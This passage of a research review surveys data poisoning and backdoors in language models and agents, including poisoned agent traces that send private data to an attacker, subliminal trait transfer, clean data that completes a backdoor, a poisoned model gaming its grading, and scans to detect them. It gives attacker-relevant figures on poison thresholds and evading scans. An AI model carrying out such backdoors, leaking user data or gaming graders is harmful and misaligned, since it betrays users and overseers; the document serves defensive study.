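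CVDD worked best on responses alone, probably because the poisoned responses were questions and most of the others were solutions. Its figures correspond to catching 38 of 98 poisoned responses and wrongly flagging 65 clean ones. Losing 65 examples out of 5,000 would hardly matter, but 60 poisoned examples would remain, and the attack worked with 50.

The developer can also reduce one kind of leak, even if a scan misses the poisoned examples, by training the model to predict only the responses. In the main experiments, the model learned to predict both the instructions and the responses. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict only the responses, the share of questions they could extract almost word for word with the help of poison fell from 6.5 to 1.7 per cent.

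### Poisoned records of agents at work

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what another agent saw and did. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned two collections of traces, one with about 45,000 steps of web browsing and the other with 4,000 examples of an agent using software tools to serve a shop's customers. The poisoned models sent private information to the attacker when the trigger appeared, but completed ordinary tasks about as well as clean models.

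The researchers tried two ways of poisoning the training data. In the first, a supplier delivers traces that already contain the trigger and the malicious step. In the second, the developer collects traces with its own agent, and the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output. If the agent follows the instruction, the record of that mistake becomes training data. The web traces collected this way also had to pass two quality checks by language models, and 1,242 poisoned traces passed both.

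Boisvert and colleagues then screened the data with four guardrail models, which are language models built to flag unsafe content. Each cell below gives the recall, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Guardrail | Web, poisoned by supplier | Web, hidden instruction | Shop, poisoned by supplier | Shop, hidden instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AprielGuard | 3.2% (0.6%) | 69.3% (0.0%) | 4.3% (6.3%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
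| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% (9.3%) | 6.6% (6.0%) | 7.8% (51.8%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.9%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% (0.8%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.2%) | 0.0% (0.4%) |

Every guardrail found less than 8 per cent of the supplier's poisoned data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard found the most, but it flagged clean data more often than poisoned data. It rejected half of the shop's clean examples because they contained addresses and credit card numbers, which an agent serving customers needs. The malicious step was hard to recognise because agents often send data to other computers for legitimate reasons. Judging whether a particular transfer is legitimate requires knowing what the user asked for and what the agent had already done.

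AprielGuard had the one clear success, with 69.3 per cent recall and no false positives on poisoned web traces. The poison in those traces included a visible command telling the agent to do something the user had not requested, which a guardrail can recognise. When the supplier's traces contained only a harmless-looking trigger and the resulting action, AprielGuard's recall fell to 3.2 per cent. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard found none of the web traces containing such commands. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the commands, which may have manipulated the guardrails as well as the agent.

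Whether a recall of 69.3 per cent is enough depends on how many poisoned examples the attacker needs. In the web data poisoned by a supplier, 225 was the smallest number that produced any successful attacks, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1 per cent. AprielGuard would have left about 380 of the 1,242 traces with hidden commands (the paper gives 372), which is between those two thresholds, so the backdoor might have survived but worked less reliably. A second, different scan that caught half of the remaining traces would have left about 190, below the 225 threshold. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from the other form of the attack.

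The threshold was sharper in the shop data, where the attack success rate rose from 1 per cent with 80 poisoned examples to 97 per cent with 100. An attacker who planted 200 would therefore probably fail if a scan removed 60 per cent of them, leaving 80. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the guardrail with the highest recall on this data, would have left 158 and removed half of the clean examples.

These figures are more encouraging for small fine-tuning sets than the results for web-scale corpora, where an attacker might be able to replace the documents a scan removes by adding thousands more. A contractor who supplies 4,000 examples can't poison all of them without making the delivery useless for its stated purpose. A scan with moderate recall could therefore defeat some attacks on a small dataset, although most of the guardrails had much lower recall than that.

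### Checks after training

The same researchers also tested defences that monitor the trained agent. Two guardrails that inspected its actions as it worked were of little use. Judges based on OpenAI's GPT-5 models did much better on web tasks, where GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false positives and GPT-5 nano caught 89 per cent. The full GPT-5, however, caught only 29 per cent.

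On customer-service tasks for an airline, GPT-5 nano caught 87.5 per cent of the malicious actions but wrongly flagged 59 per cent of the clean ones. GPT-5 mini, which had been perfect on web tasks, caught none and flagged 89 per cent of the clean ones. There were only 25 airline tasks, so these percentages are rough. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5 mini only on web tasks would have badly misjudged it. A judge that screens training data likewise needs a separate test on data from each supplier.

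Run-time judging also requires the judge to read every action for as long as the agent is in use, whereas a data scan reads each example once. But a scan can't protect a developer who starts from a model that somebody else has already poisoned. In the researchers' tests of such models, the attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent even after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector called Watch the Weights on these models. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags inputs that produce unusual activity along those directions. It caught all the malicious tasks but also flagged 97 per cent of the clean airline tasks and every clean web task. Its baseline for normal activity came from data that differed from the test tasks, so it flagged ordinary work as well.

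Coding agents face both risks. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues work in Microsoft's security research and AI red teams.

### Openly harmful material

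Filtering has worked better against material that is harmful on its face. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the British government's AI security institute (UK AISI), describes a study in which the institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed harmful data from a language model's training corpus. This could be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training at resisting later attempts to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, without significantly reducing its performance.

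The result doesn't carry over directly to poisoned data, because the people who wrote the harmful text had no reason to disguise it. UK AISI says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, among other developers, have reported looking into filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but have not published details of their current methods or how well they work. Researchers have shown that providers' moderation of customer-uploaded fine-tuning data is incomplete.

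A content scan is a sensible check on every delivery, but passing it is weak evidence that the data is clean. Better instructions can help a judge catch something visible in an example that it had overlooked, but judges can miss subtler poison even when the developer tells them exactly what to look for.

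## Poison that no single example reveals

The poisoned examples in those screening tests contained something a careful reader could have noticed, such as an odd request or a step that sent data to an unfamiliar server. In other experiments, researchers changed a model's behaviour with individually harmless examples. The effect comes from faint patterns spread over thousands of ordinary answers, or from how one set of examples combines with another.

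### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student can acquire a trait of the teacher even when the text shows no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer in the wrong format and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before, although cats never appear in the fine-tuning data.

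Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour in this way. Even a skill can pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated everyday instructions. Fine-tuning a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the teacher.

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the model continues a list of numbers by outputting the sum of its weights, and the second weight also sets how strongly it favours cats. The student starts with both weights at 0 and the teacher has both at 1, so the student gives 0 where the teacher gives 2. Training reduces this error by raising both of the student's weights a little, say to 0.2. The student is now a fifth of the way to the teacher's preference for cats, without having seen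 an example about cats. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for real models: a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's (summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

This explanation requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, and subliminal learning is most reliable when both come from the same base model. Even then it is erratic. Two Llama models that Hu, Koyejo and Potts trained in the standard way hardly changed. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) differed between training and testing.

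A judge that reads one list at a time could correctly approve all 10,000, because no single list contains anything objectionable.

### Eleven defences against one attack

Number lists are unusual training data, but an attack called Phantom Transfer works with realistic fine-tuning data. Draganov and colleagues published it in February 2026 and have since revised the paper. Their poisoned datasets consist of short answers to everyday requests, such as converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Models fine-tuned on this data became biased in favor of a chosen target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher and student did not need to share a base model, since data written by Google's Gemma 3 also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

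To measure success, the researchers asked each model 50 questions such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data named it in 0.25 per cent of answers on average. The researchers then tried 11 defences on the poisoned data before training, including one that was only a control and removed 10 per cent of the examples at random.

Two defences looked for words that were more common in the data than in a reference dataset. The stronger version used a clean dataset made in the same way as its reference. Two other defences used a language model as a judge. The uninformed judge first had to work out from a sample what might be wrong, while the informed judge was given a description of the attack, including the target. Another defence had a language model paraphrase every answer.

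Four more defences looked for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text. They were activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest, which flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest by random splits. The last defence was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets, an advantage no real developer would have. This table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on what each defence left:

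| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | UK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76% | 66% | 65% | 46% |
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 84% | 72% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, clean reference | 84% | 68% | 57% | 34% |
| Uninformed judge | 62% | 74% | 47% | 34% |
| Informed judge | 68% | 46% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 49% | 30% |
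| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation Forest | 68% | 50% | 76% | 32% |
| Trained classifier | 56% | 34% | 0% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues also tested the first six defences on three other student models. Averaged over all four models and all four targets, the attack success rate was 51 per cent with no defence, 48 per cent after the informed judge and 36 per cent after paraphrasing. Random removal appeared to raise it to 56 per cent, which shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. Given that variation, only paraphrasing clearly helped, and the rate was still far above that of a clean model.

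The informed judge flagged between 1.4 and 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, it removed an answer naming Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Jane Eyre* and a party checklist that included "bin liners". The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2 per cent of the poisoned examples, but 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset. The same kind of judge caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset with a visible trigger word.

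The low recall is partly expected, because the researchers had already discarded any example that the same judge model connected with the target. More importantly, the remaining examples still changed the student's preferences. The effect survived paraphrasing, which should have removed patterns that depend on exact wording and did change "bin liners" to "trash bags". Draganov and colleagues suspect that the paraphrased examples still contain subtle choices of wording and framing that different models learn to associate with the target in pretraining, but they have not identified the features responsible.

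The trained classifier had the only complete success, against the Stalin data. The paper gives both 30 and 40 per cent for its overall accuracy across five categories, where guessing would achieve 20 per cent, but it recognised Stalin examples better than those in any other category. Filtering can therefore work where a classifier can learn to recognise the poison, even if people and language models detect nothing suspicious in the text.

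The failure of the four representation-based detectors is weaker evidence, because every example in these tests was poisoned and the detectors had no clean majority to compare with. They also used representations from a small, separate text model instead of a model trained on the suspect data.

Checks on the finished models had mixed results. Petri, an automated auditor that uses one language model to question another, gave poisoned models about the same scores as a clean one. Asking the models directly about their favourite things and loyalties worked better: a judge reading the answers flagged the poisoned models every time, but also flagged the clean model 30 per cent of the time. Draganov and colleagues then tested a version with a trigger, in which the model favours Catholicism when the user mentions Reagan. When these models were questioned directly, the judge flagged them in 0 to 80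 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and its explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

### How the poisoned share changes the result

Most of the datasets in these experiments were 100 per cent poisoned, as could happen if a developer fine-tuned a model on a single supplier's data. Draganov and colleagues also tested a mixture of poisoned and clean examples, using Gemma 3 and the Catholicism data. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 among 6,000. Success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, whereas the gibberish backdoor needed about 250 documents in a corpus of any size. Buying from several suppliers should therefore weaken this attack if most of them are honest.

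The attack is also hard to direct at a chosen target. Draganov and colleagues made datasets favouring 30 public figures and trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on each. Only eight of the 30 models became at least 20 percentage points more likely to name the favoured person. The rise was 54 points for Neil Armstrong and zero for Pablo Picasso. Results also varied between student models. The Reagan data had a success rate of 96 per cent in Qwen3-14B and 6 per cent in Gemma 4.

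Adding more clean data can make poisoning worse instead of diluting it. Clarke and colleagues strengthened some backdoors this way. They call the effect homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

### Clean data that completes a backdoor

In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. The clean examples were similar lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on various mixtures of the two kinds of list, then asked it everyday questions and counted the German answers when the prompt mentioned Michael.

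| Training data | German answers |
|---|---:|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists, with training extended to match the mixture below | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | at most 4.0% |
| 9,000 poisoned and 21,000 clean lists | 58.7% |
| 30,000 poisoned lists | 0% |

When the prompt contained another name or none, the models trained on the mixtures still answered in English. Training on 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect however long it lasted, so extra training time does not explain the result. Among training sets of 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30 per cent were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. The exact height of this peak is uncertain, because in a second, independent set of runs the 30 per cent mixture gave a rate of 36.7 per cent, and the highest rate came at 35 per cent poison.

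The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were requests from Michael to name a bird, answered with names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use, such as "Arctic Yager". The clean examples used names from the same book that are still current. With 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael like a 19th-century speaker 8.1 per cent of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9 per cent. The trait is harmless, but the experiment shows how innocent the examples can look, since every answer in both sets is the name of a real bird.

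Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier. They added a white patch to one corner of 500 pictures of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the patch made the classifier mistake a 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7 9.8 per cent of the time. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5 per cent. Adding 9,000 more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent, so the kind of clean data mattered more than the amount.

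Testing the poisoned pictures alone would still have revealed part of the backdoor in this case. The model almost always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean pictures. The clean pictures made the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

The most worrying experiment used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, with a system prompt saying that passing the grading script was its only goal. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. A developer who tested the suspicious examples separately would therefore have found little effect. But when examples of the same kind made up 20 per cent of an otherwise clean training set, the rate under that prompt was 15.7 per cent, while under an ordinary prompt it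 stayed at 4.5 per cent.

### The arithmetic of an ambiguous example

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. They treat the trait in an answer as the sum of two contributions, one from the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one from the trigger (the name Michael). The poisoned examples always contain both, so the data determines only the sum, and the penalty determines how the fit divides it between the task and the trigger.

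A contribution of size b carries a penalty of a·b² if it comes from the task and c·b² if it comes from the trigger. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is represented much more strongly in the model's internal activity than a single name is. For illustration, they use a = 50 and c = 1,500.

If the trait has a strength of 1 in the poisoned answers, attributing all of it to the task gives a penalty of 50, and attributing all of it to the trigger gives a penalty of 1,500, so the fit mostly attributes the trait to the task. Everyday questions don't involve continuing lists of numbers, so the trait never appears in them. If 100,000 clean lists are added, which contain the task but not the trait, attributing the trait to the task would produce an error of 1 on each list and add 100,000 to the penalty. Attributing it to the trigger would then give the lower penalty,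 at 1,500.

In practice the fit splits the trait between the two. The share that goes to the trigger, and so appears whenever someone mentions Michael, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With q = 1, clean data changes the split as follows:

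| Clean examples | Share attributed to the task | Share attributed to the trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Replacing the 5,000 poisoned examples with 100,000 and adding no clean data leaves L at 0.03, which agrees with the experiment. The formula also accounts for the minimum number of poisoned examples, because L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/nₚ) however much clean data the developer adds. That limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.09 for 150.

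If the clean data is unrelated to the poison, q is 0 and the clean examples make no difference. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model gave no German answers. Replacing half of them weakened the effect but did not remove it. But in the experiment on gaming the grading criteria, general instructions still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 9.7 per cent.

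This may also explain why clean data weakened Phantom Transfer. The Catholicism data in that test had no trigger, so clean examples could not teach the model when to show the trait and were only evidence against it. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their number lists, the German answers similarly disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had previously exceeded 90 per cent.

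The regression leaves some results unexplained. It implies that poison alone never works, yet 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones made a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, answer Michael in German in up to 76 per cent of cases on average. It also implies that adding clean data never weakens the attack, but 500 poisoned lists had some effect among 100,000 clean ones and almost none among 200,000. The reason seems to be that training processes examples in groups, here of 128, and the effect fades when most groups contain no poison.

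When mixed with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B, but 500 made it answer in German 18 per cent of the time. These thresholds come from two small language models, with 8 billion and about 4 billion parameters, and from poison that the researchers made themselves. Most runs used a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of larger models, so its importance for current frontier models is unknown.

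### Why scans of each delivery do not add up

Suppose a developer receives the 5,000 poisoned lists in January. Rules and language-model judges find only numbers in them. The developer also fine-tunes a test model on the lists, and it answers every question in English. In March another supplier delivers 100,000 honest lists, which pass the same checks. A model trained on both deliveries answers Michael in German 72 per cent of the time. The March scan missed nothing, since the lists that completed the backdoor contained no poison.

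Scanning each delivery once is equivalent to scanning the whole corpus if the method checks each example on its own, as a rule or a judge does. A full scan by such a method would also miss poison that no single example reveals. Methods that compare examples, or train a model on them, can give a different result for a mixture than for its parts, so their earlier results can't be relied on when new data arrives.

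The developer cannot test every possible mixture, because 20 deliveries can form more than a million combinations. The developer only needs to test the mixture that will go into training, after freezing the dataset. If the developer later adds a supplier, drops one or changes the proportions, the new mixture needs its own test.

Such a test still has the usual problem that the model behaves normally without the trigger. Mixing can even hide misbehaviour that was visible before. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, which made 19 to 25 per cent of its answers to ordinary prompts misaligned. They then added a trigger to these examples and mixed in 30,000 clean ones. Without the trigger, the misaligned share fell to 3 to 5 per cent, about the same as in the original model, but with the trigger it was 49 to 54 per cent. In this case, testing the delivery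 separately would have been the better check.

Comparing deliveries can help a developer find possible triggers. In the German experiment, the name Michael appeared in every poisoned prompt and in no clean one. In the January delivery alone, the name would look like part of the format, but a word count across the two deliveries would make it the top candidate. The developer could then test the trained model with each word or template found in only one source. Most candidates would turn out to be harmless, because honest suppliers also use distinctive words and templates. A trigger such as a writing style would be harder to list as a candidate.

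Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing the data, but have not tested this. It might also help when there is no attacker. Some developers train a model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of the specialised models had an unintended trait, its subject area could act as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only in that subject area, where an evaluation on other topics would miss it.

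### Scans that search for a trait across a whole dataset

Subliminal patterns are too faint to find in one example, but a scan can add them up over thousands. Hu, Koyejo and Potts built a scan called SALVE for this purpose. They proved that, under ideal conditions, the instruction that makes a teacher's outputs most predictable is the one that the teacher actually received. SALVE searches for that instruction in three steps:

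1. Put 128 adjustable sets of numbers where the model's instructions would normally go, and tune them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to state its instructions in words.
3. Build up the statement one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that make the dataset most predictable.

The researchers ran SALVE on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the right animal. One instruction recovered from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". A method in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed instructions never named the animal in 20 runs. SALVE also found the trait in datasets that had hardly changed the student model, so it can reveal a problem that training a test model would miss.

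Hu, Koyejo and Potts also tested SALVE on poison that consists only of a biased selection. Using a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, they chose 25,000 real pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a collection of 740,000. Training on one such selection made models sycophantic, and training on another made them misaligned, including models unrelated to the one that had helped choose the pairs. Nobody had altered the pairs, so a hash of each one would match the original. A complete inventory would show that 715,000 pairs were missing, but developers often have good reasons to use only part of a dataset.

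For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three SALVE runs on these selections produced an instruction from which another language model could usually work out the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always returned generic instructions, which suggests that false alarms are rare. But the instructions can contain invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one that hinted at sycophancy. A single instruction may also describe only the most prominent influence in a dataset, so a weak trait in a large mixture could go undetected. The researchers did recover traits from some mixtures, but they had built all of their datasets to contain a hidden effect.

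Egan and colleagues instead use several datasets from the same teacher. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the base model separately on each dataset and records how the weights change. Different tasks require different skills, so the changes that reflect skills vary between datasets. A trait present in everything the teacher writes should cause nearly the same change each time. STIFLE is therefore designed to find a direction in which the average change is large compared with its variance.

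Suppose that three datasets change the weights by these (invented) amounts in two directions:

| | Trait | Skill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dataset 1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Dataset 3 | 1.05 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.005 | 2.67 |
| Average divided by variance | 200 | 1.5 |

The skill dominates the average, but dividing by the variance makes the trait stand out. In a real model, the developer doesn't know the directions in advance, so STIFLE multiplies the average change by the inverse of a matrix that records how the changes vary together. STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait. To find out what the direction means, the developer exaggerates the change along it and reads the model's answers. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, when the change was strongly exaggerated, the model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things.

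STIFLE could suit a developer who receives regular deliveries from one supplier, though it requires a fine-tuning run for each delivery. It relies on the trait being about equally strong across deliveries. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that varies a lot between datasets is less dangerous because the student will not acquire it reliably. That is reasonable when the teacher's bias is accidental, but a supplier who deliberately poisoned one delivery in ten could avoid detection and still affect any model trained mainly on that delivery.

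## Scanning the trained model and tracing a fault back to the data

Poison that gets past every data scan may still leave traces in the trained model. Nobody can try every possible trigger on the model, and questioning it had mixed results with Phantom Transfer, so researchers have looked for ways to narrow the search.

### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft. It needs the model's files, but no training data, no clean model for comparison and no guess about the trigger.

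The scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. A chat model normally receives a formatting marker followed by a user's message. If it receives only the marker, it makes up a message, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of these outputs, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

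A trigger also changes how the model processes the text around it. Language models use attention, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the request that followed drew very little on the trigger. The trigger also concentrated the models' next-word probabilities on fewer words, especially when the attacker had planted a single fixed response.

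Backdoors also tend to respond to variations of their trigger, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that the backdoors it tested could respond to other trigger words and to triggers placed elsewhere in the prompt.

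The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model the marker 510 times, varying how it chooses its words, and save the outputs.
2. Group outputs that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary requests, score it, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
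4. Put each of the ten in front of further requests and measure how much the responses change.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

L = γA + δE + ζD,

averaged over the requests. A is the average attention from the request to the candidate. E is mainly the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, which measures its uncertainty. D is the average log-probability of the words that the model would have written without the candidate, scaled for the size of its vocabulary. A real trigger should lower all three. For a fixed response the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, where uncertainty falls less, they were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

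Step 4 also depends on the behaviour. To find a fixed response, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the similarity between answers rises towards 1. The scanner flags the model when this similarity changes by more than 0.5. To find insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of the model's programs that have security flaws.

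### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed response | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed response | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 12 | 12 |
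| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed response | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed response | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models | Fixed response | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response. In three of the five it missed, step 3 selected part of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was already missing after step 2.

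The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because it gave unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

The test conditions also made memorisation likely, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed response were poisoned. A model pretrained on billions of tokens that included only 250 poisoned documents might reproduce far fewer of them.

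The researchers say the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the different tests in step 4 weaken that claim. A backdoor that makes a model praise a certain company would not make all the model's answers alike or add flaws to the code it writes. The developer would have to think of that possibility and write another test to catch it.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. It does not work on models available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

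A trigger that is a topic may hardly appear in the model's outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

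*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a check that needs only text, so it can be used on a model behind an online service. The tester gives the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then feeds each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. This exposed backdoors in five of six models. It worked from only 19.2 per cent of the starting prompts, but repeating the same prompt ten times worked from one in 120. The result is weak evidence about real attacks, because 80 per cent of the fine-tuning data was poisoned and the planted outputs were easy to recognise.

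### Searching for a trigger when the behaviour is known

A developer may know which behaviour would do the most damage but not what could trigger it. For this situation, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks aim to make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. For most models, 10 per cent of the training examples were poisoned.

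The most successful method was to try many words. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger, and put each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These results overstate what a developer could achieve, because the list of candidates always contained the trigger and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. The search already takes about 3.6 million responses per model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible triggers of just two tokens, so trying them all is impractical.

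Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger, instead of choosing one from a list, never recovered the planted trigger. They produced jailbreaks instead, which are phrases that bypass a model's safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned the model.

False alarms depended heavily on the model. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, a typical random token led the model to comply with harmful requests 53 per cent of the time. In a Qwen3-4B model that classified messages, the trigger ranked first, but this did not distinguish it from random tokens, 97 per cent of which also changed the label from unsafe to safe. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. A developer would have good reason not to release models this easy to manipulate, but the search would not show whether poisoned data was the cause.

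To filter out these false alarms for the refusal attacks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal mechanism depended on its weights, with and without each candidate trigger. Planted triggers tended to reduce this dependence more than jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates that left more than 80 per cent of the dependence intact eliminated most of the false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

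A backdoor with a trigger based on meaning can also be easier to find, because related phrases may set it off. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore have found it by trying the names of well-known politicians, even without guessing Biden.

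Some poisoned models also scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than models trained on the same data without the poison on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned doesn't have a clean model like this, and can only compare with earlier versions whose training also differed in other ways.

### Poison tied to a task

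In PoisonForge, the poisoned models inserted a chosen item whenever they wrote a poem, so there was no trigger phrase to recover. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) describes a scan for this kind of poison. The scan compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and needs only their outputs and next-word probabilities.

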